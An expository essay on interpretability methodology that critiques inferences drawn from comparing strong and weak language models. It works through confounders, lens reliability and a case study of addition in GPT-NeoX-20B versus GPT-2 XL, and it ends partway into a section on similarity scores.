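# Comparing Strong and Weak Language Models in Mechanistic Interpretability: What Differences in Capability Reveal and What They Confound

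## What a comparison of a strong and a weak model can show

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by identifying which internal parts are responsible and how they work together. One common way to study language models is to compare a model that performs a task well with one that performs it badly, and look for something inside the first that the second lacks. For example, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) found a division of labour between two kinds of module in a model that adds well but none in a model that adds badly, and suggested that this division is crucial to arithmetic.

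Comparing a strong and a weak model helps researchers choose which parts to study, because a model has too many to study one by one and most have little to do with the task. But the two models usually also differ in size, training data and design. They may differ in capability, which is their general level of ability across tasks, as well as in proficiency, which is how well each does on one stated task under one stated prompt and scoring rule. A researcher who wants to explain a gap in proficiency has to show that the internal difference produced it, since both could be by-products of something else.

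### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model processes it. Vocabularies differ, so 143 may be one token for one model and two or three for another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the training objective of the most common kind of model as next-token prediction, which means outputting the token most likely to follow a given sequence. After the prompt "143 + 81 =", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If 224 is a single token and the model adds correctly, 224 gets the highest probability.

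Nearly all large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same design. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds something to that vector. Interpretability researchers call the running total at each token position the residual stream.

A layer has two modules. The attention module moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what a single head does: it reads the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and writes the weighted combination into the current stream. The MLP, or feed-forward module, comes next and works on each position separately. It cannot fetch anything from elsewhere in the text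 and can only transform what is already in the stream. With *x* for the residual stream at the start of a layer, and leaving out some rescaling steps, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the update as

*x*′ = *x* + Attention(*x*)

*x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

where *x*″ is what the next layer receives. At the top of the stack the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by an output matrix. This yields one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

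Every module only adds to the stream, so the score for "224" is a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. Researchers can use this sum to work out how much each part contributed directly, but not what the score would have been without that part, because later modules also use its output.

### Four tools

Early decoding, also known as the logit lens, applies the final output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This gives the token that the model would predict if it ended at that layer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes the final rescaling step in the procedure. The prediction is meaningful only if middle layers encode information in the same coordinates as the last layer, and Zhang and colleagues caution that this may not hold in models whose representations rotate substantially from layer to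 layer.

Activation patching is an intervention in which the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, say "143 + 81 =" and "143 + 92 =", and copies a single activation from the second run into the first. If *F* is the score of the original answer, the effect is Δ*F* = *F*(patched) − *F*(original), and a large change means the activation matters to the answer. A variant, ablation, overwrites the activation with zero or an average value.

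A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read some quantity, such as the first number in a sum, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the quantity in readable form, but the model may not use it.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers test it by disabling the rest of the model. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of task behaviour that remains.

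Zhang and colleagues rank these tools by the causal claims they can support. They rate early decoding as correlational, probing as weak, and patching and circuit discovery as strong. These ratings apply to claims about a single model. Patching provides strong evidence because it changes one activation and leaves everything else in the network as it was. Nothing is held fixed between two separately trained models, so the comparison between them remains uncontrolled even if a researcher patches each one carefully.

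### From a difference to an explanation

The inference runs as follows.

1. Model A succeeds at a task.
2. Model B fails at it.
3. A researcher finds an internal feature M in A.
4. The same search does not turn up M in B.
5. The researcher concludes that M explains A's success.

Steps 1 to 4 are observations, and any one of them can be wrong (a search can miss something that is there). Even if all four are right, step 5 may mean any of three things, and papers often shift between these meanings.

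Finding M in A but not in B may mean that models that do the task well tend to have M and models that do it badly tend not to. A single pair is weak evidence for this. Suppose that a feature has no bearing on the task and appears at random in half of all models. The chance that it appears in A but not in B is a quarter, so a researcher who inspects 200 such features can expect about 50 of them to match the difference in success by chance. Comparing more models makes such coincidences less likely. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, criticises most circuit analysis for looking at only one model, often at one checkpoint (a saved copy from a single moment in training). It argues that researchers can trust a link between a mechanism and a behaviour once they have confirmed it throughout training and across different settings. It also describes how neurons that activate for specific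 output classes once seemed promising for interpretation, until their selectivity turned out to be a side effect of training.

Step 5 may also mean that M is necessary for A's success. This claim is only about A, so comparing A with B does not help test it. Researchers can test it by removing M from A and checking whether accuracy falls. The result holds for the prompts tested and may not generalize much further. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports that an attention head can pass the usual patching tests within a prompt, but that passing them does not establish that the head would play the same role in interventions across prompts.

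M can be necessary for A's performance without accounting for the gap between the two models. Deleting the vectors that represent the input tokens makes A's arithmetic collapse, so those vectors are necessary, but B has such vectors too, and they explain none of the difference. A claim about the gap requires two further facts, how A would perform without M and how B would perform with it. Suppose A scores 80% and B scores 5%, removing M lowers A's score to 30%, and installing M in B by some method raises B's score to 15%. M then adds 50 points to A's score and only 10 to B's, presumably because it depends on other parts that B lacks. Neither number is M's share of the 75-point gap, and a researcher who reports only the first will lead readers to overestimate what M does by itself.

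### The comparison as a causal diagram

A causal diagram shows where the difficulty comes from. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. On the left are four points: the model's size, its training data, its architecture (the arrangement of its layers and modules) and its tokenizer. Proficiency is on the right. M is in the middle, next to the reading that a tool returns, which researchers observe and use to infer M. An arrow runs from M to the reading; without this link, the tool would be useless. Another arrow may run from M to proficiency, and this is the link researchers hope to show.

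Each of the four points on the left could also have an arrow to each of the other three, and all twelve of these extra arrows are plausible. Training data full of sums can produce M, and can also raise accuracy by supplying sums for the model to memorise. A tokenizer that splits 224 into three digits makes the model produce the answer in three steps, which requires a different internal procedure and also changes how hard the task is. Architecture can move M to different layers without altering what it does. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studied how models handle filler-gap dependencies, as in "what did Mary buy", where "what" stands for the missing object of "buy". The mechanism was present at every size, but models with more layers carried it out in earlier layers. A researcher who checked only the layer where one model had it could easily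 have reported it missing from another. Size can also affect the tool directly, because some scores change with a model's size or accuracy even when the mechanism they are meant to measure does not.

The researcher observes only that A and B differ in the reading and in proficiency. In the diagram, the arrow from M to proficiency can connect these two differences. Any point on the left with arrows to both can also connect them, in which case M may contribute nothing.

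### Confounders and mediators

A confounder is a factor that affects both the internal feature and proficiency, so that the two go together without one causing the other. Suppose that A's training data contained a lot of arithmetic and B's contained little, and that this data produced M in A but also helped A in ways unrelated to M. Measuring the effect of M on accuracy then requires comparing models trained on the same data. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, treat this as the textbook case of a good control, because holding a common cause fixed closes the indirect path between the two variables and leaves an unbiased estimate of the effect.

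A mediator is a step on the way from cause to effect. In the same example, M is a mediator if the question is whether arithmetic-rich data improve accuracy, because the data produce M and M improves accuracy. *The curse of dimensionality*, an epidemiological study of diarrhoea among children in western Kenya, describes the same relationship in general terms: if exposure A confounds the effect of exposure B, then B mediates the effect of A. Whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator depends on which effect the researcher wants to estimate.

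The distinction matters in practice because adjusting for a mediator removes the effect that passes through it. Adjusting for a variable means comparing only cases with the same value of it, whether by regression, matching or leaving some cases out. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether arithmetic-rich data help and, to make the comparison fair, selects only models in which M is equally strong. The comparison then excludes any benefit the data bring through M. Cinelli and colleagues write that such an adjustment "will block the very effect we want to estimate".

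A small linear model makes the sizes visible. Let *D* be the amount of arithmetic in the training data, *M* the strength of the mechanism and *Y* the accuracy in percentage points, with

*M* = *aD* and *Y* = *bM* + *cD*.

One more unit of *D* raises accuracy by *ab* + *c* in total, but only by *c* with *M* held fixed. If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 40 and *c* = 10, the total effect is 30 points and the adjusted estimate is 10. If the data work through *M* alone, then *c* = 0 and the adjusted estimate is zero, however much the data helped. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, note this special case and add that the error does not always shrink the effect. If arithmetic crowded out other useful text, so that *c* = −10 instead, the true total would be a gain of 10 points, but the adjusted estimate would be a loss of 10. In their own simulated example, higher education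 raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, and by 13 once they adjusted for smoking, which lies on the path between the two.

The same equations show how ignoring a confounder leads to error. If A and B differ by one unit of *D*, and *c* is again 10, the gap in accuracy is 30 points, of which M causes 20. Someone who credits M with the whole gap overstates its effect by half.

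Partial versions of the mistake are easier to make. Smit and colleagues point out that adjusting for something downstream of a mediator partly adjusts for the mediator itself. Researchers sometimes choose two models with equal language-modelling loss, the average error in next-token prediction, to hold general capability constant. If M makes a model better at predicting text with numbers in it, M also lowers the loss, so matching on loss will hide some of the training data's effect through M. Whether to match on loss therefore depends on the research question, which researchers ought to state before they pick their models.

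### Two models, five differences

Matching on data alone would not rescue most published pairs, because they differ in several respects at once. Say that A and B differ in size, data, architecture, tokenizer and random seed (the seed sets the starting values of the parameters, among other things). In the most convenient case each difference contributes its own number of points and the contributions simply add up:

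gap = size + data + architecture + tokenizer + seed.

The comparison gives only one number, the total gap between the models. If the gap is 75 points, all 75 may come from the data, or all from size, or 15 from each of the five factors, or 90 from size with 15 lost to a poor tokenizer. More test questions would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much each factor contributed. Looking inside the models doesn't separate the factors either, because the presence of M in A is another difference with the same five possible causes.

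If the effects of the factors simply add, six models would be enough, a baseline and five others that each change one factor. That assumption is optimistic, because a large model may gain more from arithmetic data than a small one does. If factors can interact like this, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and a single pair of models covers only two. Each combination also needs several training runs, because results vary by chance from run to run. This is why matched pairs are appealing, where two models share everything the experimenter can hold fixed except one stated factor.

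### What "the same mechanism" means in two models

Step 4 of the inference assumes that a researcher would recognise M in B. This is not straightforward for attention heads, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. An attention module sums its heads' outputs, so swapping head 1 and head 4, including their weights, would not change the model's behaviour. Head 2 of layer 4 in one model therefore doesn't correspond to head 2 of layer 4 in another just because the numbers match. Layer numbers do have meaning, since information passes through the layers in order, but layer 20 can be near the top of one model and halfway up another.

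*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. A finding about one instance is evidence about another only if the two correspond in some respect, and Trott proposes five axes of correspondence. Trott's companion post from autumn 2025, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, uses the example of "noun phrase heads", imagined heads that link adjectives to their nouns. The table applies the five axes to this example.

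| Axis | What two components must share | A claim about noun phrase heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Disabling them causes similar errors in both models |
| Developmental | When they emerge in training | They appear after about the same number of training tokens |
| Positional | Where they sit | They occur about halfway up both stacks |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | They draw on previous-token heads in both models |
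| Configurational | Their geometry | They occupy corresponding regions of the space of weights |

Trott tested two of the axes on one of the simplest mechanisms, the 1-back head, which directs attention from each token to the one just before it. The study used four sizes of the open Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds of each size and 16 checkpoints per run. For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention that went to the preceding token in sentences from English stories. The heads emerged at nearly the same time across runs, at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different sizes at 0.95. The heads' location varied much more. Even among seeds of the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some and in layer 4 in others.

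Model size also affected 1-back attention. Larger models developed it earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak. All the Pythia models saw the same data, so neither data nor tokenizer can explain the difference. Someone who compared a proficient 410-million-parameter model with a poor 14-million-parameter one on any task would find stronger 1-back attention in the proficient model, and might well conclude that it caused the model's success.

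Differences between seeds matter for the same reason. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams training the same architecture on the same data would get the same heads, and warns against treating a circuit from one training run as definitive. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines Trott's question for heads that help to settle the meaning of ambiguous words, using nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model and 154 checkpoints of each. *Position* cites Rivière and Trott's finding that the layers of the most important such heads vary from seed to seed. If two equally good models can differ in this way, a difference in layer between a good and a bad model is weak evidence about why one performs better.

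Trott concedes that the functional axis is probably the only one strictly needed to say that two circuits do the same thing, and regards the others as extra grounds for confidence. The 1-back study did not test function, because it recorded where heads attend and not what their attention contributes to the output. Function is also harder to test when comparing a strong and a weak model. The usual test is to disable the component and measure how much accuracy drops. If B already scores close to zero, its accuracy can barely drop, so the test gives the same result whether B has a working copy of M that a later step fails to use or no trace of M at all. Researchers then have to rely on probes and early decoding, the tools with the least causal support, for the model in which they want to show that M is absent.

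Sun and Toneva (2026) give a more formal answer in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They call two explanations equivalent if every model that fits one also fits the other. This lets them test whether two models share a mechanism without having to describe it. They alter the parts of a model outside its circuit for the task to produce variants that should work the same way as the original. They check whether a variant's internal representations are closer to those of its own original or to those of the other model. The models score 1, and count as equivalent, if the two outcomes are equally common, and score 0 if a variant is always closer to its own original.

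To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list and two count its members. They built 100 models for each procedure, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. The sorting models scored 0.43 on average against models with other sorting procedures, but 0.01 against the counting models. Models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore have clearly different mechanisms. Sun and Toneva then tested trained models on indirect-object identification, a task that asks for "Mary" after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Researchers had already mapped circuits for this task in both GPT-2 and Pythia models. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, across a wide range of model sizes, but only 0.13 between them.

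That last figure is a concern for comparisons between model families, because it shows a difference in mechanism on a task for which both families have working circuits. If one family had been poor at the task, the same difference would have looked like the reason. Differences in size can also mislead. Sun and Toneva note that *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found more components in the circuits of larger models even where the underlying procedure stayed the same, so a count of components alone would wrongly suggest a change of mechanism. The new test is also limited for strong-and-weak pairs, because it starts from a circuit in each model, and a model that fails the task may not have one.

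## A worked case: addition in GPT-NeoX-20B and GPT-2 XL

Baeumel and colleagues found their division of labour by comparing GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2022, with GPT-2 XL, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 series from 2019. They wanted to know how language models do simple arithmetic, and chose these two because they differ drastically in how well they do it.

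Their prompts contain no solved examples. One reads "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", and the correct next token is 442. They built four datasets of 500 different queries, covering addition and subtraction, each with small numbers (operands and result up to 99) and large ones (up to 520). They stopped at 520 because both models' vocabularies have a single token for every integer up to there. Either model can therefore give the whole answer in one step, which removes the most obvious way a tokenizer could make the task harder for one of them.

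| Task | Accuracy of GPT-NeoX-20B | Accuracy of GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, small numbers | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Addition, large numbers | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Subtraction, small numbers | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Subtraction, large numbers | 0.95 | 0.00 |

### Layer by layer through GPT-NeoX-20B

Baeumel and colleagues mainly used early decoding at the last position of the prompt. They decoded twice in each of the model's 44 layers, after the attention module and after the MLP.

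On large sums, numbers start to appear around layer 9. In the readings after attention, they spike at layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, where number tokens hold between 87% and 99% of the probability on average. Numbers are much less prominent in the readings after the MLPs. They make up 10% to 40% of the ten most likely tokens in layers 9 to 17 and 30 to 43, but a number becomes the most likely token only in the last layer, 44. The authors think the rise at layer 9 could mark the point where the model recognises a numerical task.

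Some of these numbers are the operands. The first operand was the most likely token after attention in at least one layer for 49% of queries, and the second for 45%, at around layer 21 on average. Neither appeared among the top predictions after any MLP. In 64% of cases, only one operand appeared. The authors infer that the model works somewhat like a mathematical function, taking one operand as the explicit argument and holding the other in some implicit form that it gradually turns into the result.

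The operator appears much later. After attention in layer 37, "+" has an average probability of 0.99 and passes the paper's threshold in 97.6% of queries. The correct answer emerges at about layers 35 to 40, with a final sharp rise in layer 44. For small sums, it emerges as early as layer 26 and is the top prediction by layers 32 to 34. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the model may use different mechanisms for easy and hard sums.

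On small sums, "+" appears at layer 36, a few layers after the answer becomes the top prediction. No procedure can get sums right without first determining whether to add or subtract, so the operator must have reached the last position earlier, in a form that early decoding does not show.

A patching experiment in the same paper confirms this. The experiment ran the model on a prompt such as "78 + 62 =" and replaced the output of one attention module, at the last position only, with its output from "78 − 62 =". Doing this in layer 14, 23 layers before "+" becomes readable on large sums, cut the probability of the correct answer by more than 30%. Similar swaps of a single operand also had their effect in the early to middle layers. The paper conjectures that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings in the input, which later layers use.

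Early decoding can also give high probability to tokens with no clear connection to the task. On large subtractions, the token "using" reached an average probability of 0.99 after attention in layer 39, in 97.8% of queries, while the minus sign passed the same threshold in only 86.2%.

Errors may also explain part of the delay on large sums. The curves average over all queries, including the 21% of large sums and 3% of small ones that the model gets wrong. On those queries the correct answer is not the model's top prediction even at the final layer, so they lower the average much more for large sums than for small ones. Wrong answers also tend to settle later. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found, in 97% of cases, a positive but usually weak correlation between wrongness and the layer at which a model commits to its prediction. Plotting only the correctly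 solved queries would show how much of the delay remains.

### The contrast with GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, numbers appear from the first layer. The paper does not take this as a sign of understanding, because at that depth the model has not yet combined information from different positions. The top numerical prediction approaches the right size in the middle and late layers, then moves away again. Operands appear in readings taken after the MLPs as well as after attention, and the two sets of readings are generally similar.

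Baeumel and colleagues conclude from this similarity that GPT-2 XL probably lacks the division of labour they see in GPT-NeoX, where attention modules pass on information from the input and MLPs combine it into a result. They make the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the appendix they "suspect" that the lack of distinct behaviour hinders the model. In the discussion they write that the division "appears to be crucial for successful arithmetic reasoning in transformer models", and in the abstract they describe it as absent in "less proficient models", although GPT-2 XL is the only such model they examined.

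### How the two models differ

The developers' papers describe the other differences between the two models. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the stronger model. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2 mostly by how it differs from the original GPT, so some details of GPT-2 come from the earlier paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues).

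| Factor | GPT-2 XL | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 20 billion |
| Width of the residual stream | 1,600 | 6,144 |
| Layers | 48 | 44 |
| Training corpus | WebText: 40 GB of pages linked from Reddit, without Wikipedia | The Pile: over 825 GiB from 22 sources, including arXiv, code and a set of mathematics problems |
| Tokenizer | Byte-pair encoding, 50,257 tokens | Same method and size, built afresh from the Pile, with extra tokens for runs of spaces |
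| Position encoding | A learned vector for each position, added to the input | Rotary: a rotation inside attention that depends on the distance between tokens |
| Output matrix | Tied: the same matrix that turns input tokens into vectors | Separate |
| Attention and MLP | In sequence | In parallel |

The two models are most similar in depth, though GPT-2 XL, the weaker model, has slightly more layers. GPT-NeoX has 13 times as many parameters, mainly because its layers are wider. Using numbers only up to 520 removes most of the tokenizer difference. The study doesn't control for the other factors.

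Training data is a strong alternative explanation for the gap in accuracy. Black and colleagues report that GPT-NeoX and GPT-J-6B, a smaller model also trained on the Pile, consistently beat GPT-3 and the FairSeq models at arithmetic. They conjecture that this is because of the amount of mathematics in the Pile. This comparison is also confounded, because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX have almost identical architectures. But they cite a finding by Razeghi and colleagues that avoids this problem because it concerns only one model. GPT-J does better on equations that occur more often in the Pile. This finding supports the data explanation. It is also in slight tension with the conclusion that GPT-NeoX goes beyond recall, since Black and colleagues see no reason why the same pattern would not hold for GPT-NeoX.

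Differences in size and data could explain why one model adds and the other doesn't. The differences in the last two rows of the table instead change what the readings mean.

### "After attention" in a parallel block

Both models pass *s* + *a* + *m* to the next layer, where *s* is the residual stream entering the current layer, *a* is what attention adds and *m* is what the MLP adds. This notation leaves out the rescaling steps. The two models compute *m* differently.

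GPT-2 XL: *a* = Attention(*s*), then *m* = MLP(*s* + *a*)

GPT-NeoX-20B: *a* = Attention(*s*) and *m* = MLP(*s*)

Black and colleagues chose the parallel form because it trains faster; an earlier implementation had increased throughput by 15%. Hugging Face's *GPT-NeoX* documentation lists the parallel form as the default in the library that Baeumel and colleagues got the model from.

In GPT-2 XL, the MLP takes *s* + *a* as input, so this sum is a real stage of the computation. No module in GPT-NeoX receives it. A researcher can still calculate *s* + *a* for GPT-NeoX, but *s* + *m* would be an equally good halfway point, because the order of addition doesn't matter. GPT-2 XL has 96 modules that run one after another, while GPT-NeoX has 44 steps with two modules running in parallel in each.

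Baeumel and colleagues say that they decoded the residual stream once after adding the attention output and once after adding the MLP output, which describes a sequential block. They do not mention that GPT-NeoX is built differently or make clear what they decoded there. They may have calculated *s* + *a*, or decoded *a* by itself. They may also have decoded the layer's input *s* because of a misleading name in the code. Implementations of this model include a rescaling step called "post-attention", and the code of EasyDeL, a third-party version, shows that in a parallel block this step receives *s*, with nothing from that layer's attention. This third possibility fits the results badly, because each reading after attention would then be much like the reading after the previous layer's MLP, and they found the two to be very different.

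If they decoded *a* alone, one reading is a single module's contribution and the other is the running total of everything so far. We would then expect spikes of numbers to vanish by the end of the same layer, because the small vector that produces them is added to a much larger sum. In GPT-2 XL, where both readings look alike, the code may have returned two running totals, so the contrast between the models could come partly from the software.

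If they decoded *s* + *a*, then the operands can no longer be decoded once *m* is added, and the MLP computed *m* without access to *a*. That MLP therefore can't be combining the information that attention fetched in the same layer, though later MLPs could. Attention might fetch an operand in layer 14 and MLPs might work on it from layer 15 onwards, so GPT-NeoX could still divide the labour across layers. But the similarity of two readings within a layer is a poor measure of this division, because the second reading includes MLP output computed from the first in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-NeoX.

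### How reliable early decoding is in each model

Early decoding works better on some models than on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, examined the problem and proposed a remedy. The logit lens in effect assumes that all later layers add nothing to the residual stream *h*. Their tuned lens first translates *h* into the form that the output matrix expects:

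TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

They train a separate matrix *A* and vector *b* for each layer to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" reports that the plain logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but not on GPT-Neo, BLOOM or the smallest OPT model. In the last two models, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others, with a bias of about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared differ by 0.0068 bits.

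GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX are different model families despite their names, so none of this proves that the logit lens fails on GPT-NeoX-20B. Belrose and colleagues tested that model and the Pythia models, which share its architecture and training data. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens on all of them. The logit lens, which Baeumel and colleagues used, suits their weak model, GPT-2 XL, fairly well, but the tuned lens had already outperformed it on their strong model, GPT-NeoX-20B.

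This affects the finding that a number becomes the top prediction only in layer 44. Belrose and colleagues observed that the geometry of the residual stream often changes sharply at the final layer. If it does so in GPT-NeoX, an answer could be present for several layers and become readable only at the end. This can't fully explain the late appearance, because for small sums the answer becomes the top prediction about ten layers earlier in the same model.

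The tied output matrix in GPT-2 XL causes a different problem. The stream at the last position starts as the vector for "=" plus a position vector, and decoding it with the same matrix ranks tokens by how similar their vectors are to this sum. Numbers in the first layer may therefore show only that "=" and numerals have similar vectors. That would be unsurprising, but nobody seems to have checked it for these prompts. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that early layers are harder to read in tied models even with a tuned lens. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B trained on slightly different data. At the input layer, the tied version was 9.2 bits away from its final prediction and the untied version 7.0 bits. The gap narrowed in later layers. Tying does not determine whether the logit lens works, though, since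 their tied models include GPT-Neo-2.7B, where it does badly.

In newer models, too, results can depend on the choice of lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top predictions of early layers are mostly rare tokens under the logit lens but mostly common tokens under the tuned lens. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), by contrast, switching lenses made little difference on a set of reading-comprehension questions, though this was an exploratory check with a single random seed.

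*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the most relevant result for comparing model families. Nadaf calculated "function vectors", directions that make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, when added to the residual stream. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked even though the logit lens almost never found the right answer in any layer. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of the 14 such gaps on which Nadaf tried it. Adding the vector worked best in layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32, a delay much like the one between layers 14 and 37 in GPT-NeoX. The vectors steered Mistral, Llama and Gemma models equally well, but they changed the intermediate readings a great deal in Mistral models and hardly at all in Llama and Gemma models. An effective intervention can therefore show up clearly in the lens readings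 for one family and not in those for another, and a researcher who had only the readings would report a difference in mechanism.

### Which claims depend on GPT-2 XL

The patching results don't depend on the comparison with GPT-2 XL, because Baeumel and colleagues report interventions only on GPT-NeoX. They also avoid the problem of the parallel block, because the attention output *a* is a well-defined vector in both parallel and sequential designs. They give good evidence that attention at the last position, in roughly layers 12 to 19, carries information about the operands and operator that the answer depends on, in line with earlier patching work by Stolfo and colleagues. However, they cover only the attention half of the proposed division between attention and later MLPs. Baeumel and colleagues say further experiments are needed to confirm that the later MLPs rely on the information attention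 brings in.

The claims about timing and function-like processing also concern only GPT-NeoX, but they have weaker support. The claim about function-like processing depends on one of the operands not appearing in early decoding. But early decoding also failed to show the operator for more than 20 layers after the layer where patching showed it mattered, so the missing operand may have arrived in the ordinary way in a form that early decoding couldn't read.

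Only the claim that the division of labour is crucial depends on comparison with the weak model, and it has the least evidence behind it. It relies on readings from two models that differ in at least seven other respects, one of which, the wiring of the block, itself changes the readings. The study neither disrupted the division in GPT-NeoX to see whether accuracy falls nor trained a similar model in which the division does not form, which would be the obvious tests. GPT-2 XL does lack something GPT-NeoX has, as the study claims, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is the division of labour.

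### The same model with three operands

The study's second comparison is within a single model, GPT-NeoX. Baeumel and colleagues gave it problems such as "Please calculate 75 + 16 − 48 =", in four datasets of 100 problems each, one for each combination of plus and minus. Accuracy did not exceed 0.12 on any dataset.

The model seemed to manage two-operand problems with one operand visible in the readings after attention. The authors therefore predicted that, to solve three-operand problems, it would need at least two operands and both operators to appear there. In 62% of samples, at most one operand appeared, and in the two datasets that mix plus and minus, the two operators never appeared together. The authors suggest that the model fails because too little of the input reaches the last position.

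This comparison is fairer than the one with GPT-2 XL because size, training data, architecture and tokenizer are the same on both sides. But difficulty is now a confounder. A problem with three operands is longer, requires an intermediate result, and is probably rarer in the training text. Each of these differences could affect both accuracy and the readings. Choosing prompts by difficulty can distort a comparison even when the prompts all have the same form.

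The study's other figures also count against the explanation, because visible operands were neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. On large subtractions with two operands, the first operand appeared as the top reading in 43% of queries and the second in 32%, so neither appeared in at least 25%. The model got only 5% of all these queries wrong, so it must have answered at least 20% correctly without either operand ever becoming the top reading. With three operands, two or more appeared in 38% of samples, but at most 12% of samples were correct. In at least 26% of samples, then, enough operands appeared but the answer was wrong, though missing operators may explain some of these errors.

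Patching would be a better test here too. A researcher could replace the attention outputs at the last position with those from a prompt that differs only in the third operand. If the prediction stays the same whichever layers are patched, the model either isn't moving that operand's value to this position or isn't using it. If the prediction changes, the value does reach this position and the failure occurs later in the computation.

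### The pair as a source of hypotheses

Baeumel and colleagues list the restriction to two models as a limitation, and say it remains to be explored whether their findings generalize to other state-of-the-art models. They present GPT-2 XL as a side matter in an appendix, and most of their paper does not depend on it. It would therefore be unfair to judge the comparison as a controlled experiment.

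The best argument for comparing the two models is that it took little effort and produced a hypothesis specific enough to be proved false. Inspecting GPT-NeoX-20B alone would have shown that readings after attention differ from readings after the MLPs, but would have given no reason to link this difference to arithmetic in particular. The contrast with GPT-2 XL, which fails at addition, singles this feature out from many others.

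A weak model can also refute the claim that a mechanism is sufficient for a capability, though it could never confirm it. Operands appear at the last position in GPT-2 XL, which still gets every large sum wrong. If those readings are right, getting the operands there is not sufficient for addition, as the authors point out. One counterexample is enough, however much the models differ in other ways. To argue that the division of labour is necessary, a researcher would have to look for it in many models that add well.

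If the hypothesis is correct and the division matters for arithmetic, a model that adds well should have it even with sequential blocks, and a model that adds poorly should lack it even with parallel blocks. The smallest Pythia models would suit the second test because they share GPT-NeoX's architecture and training data but are much smaller. If they fail at large sums and still show the same gap between the two readings, the gap probably comes from the parallel blocks or the lens, not from skill at arithmetic.

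## How measuring tools respond to size and accuracy

Early decoding is one of several tools whose results depend on the model as well as on the mechanism being studied. Some common scores rise with a model's width or depth even when there is nothing to detect. Others divide by a quantity that approaches zero when the model fails at the task. Strong models are usually larger and more accurate than weak ones, so comparing them can run into both problems.

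### Two scores for representational similarity

Models that add well might resemble each other internally more than they resemble models that add badly. To check, a researcher gives two models the same *n* prompts and collects one vector per prompt from each, for example the residual stream at the last position. The vectors form the rows of a table *X* with *d*ₓ columns for one model and a table *Y* with *d*ᵧ columns for the other. The columns of the two tables do not correspond, and their number may differ, so similarity scores compare the relationships among prompts in one model with those in the other.

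Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is high when prompts that have similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. After subtracting the average from each column, its linear version is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses less information, because it depends only on which prompts are neighbours and not on how close they are. For each prompt, the researcher lists the *k* other prompts with the closest vectors in each model, then calculates what share of one list also appears in the other. The score is the average share over all prompts.

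Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two models' representations are, should be about zero for models with nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can be far from zero for such models, and that the error grows with the models' width.

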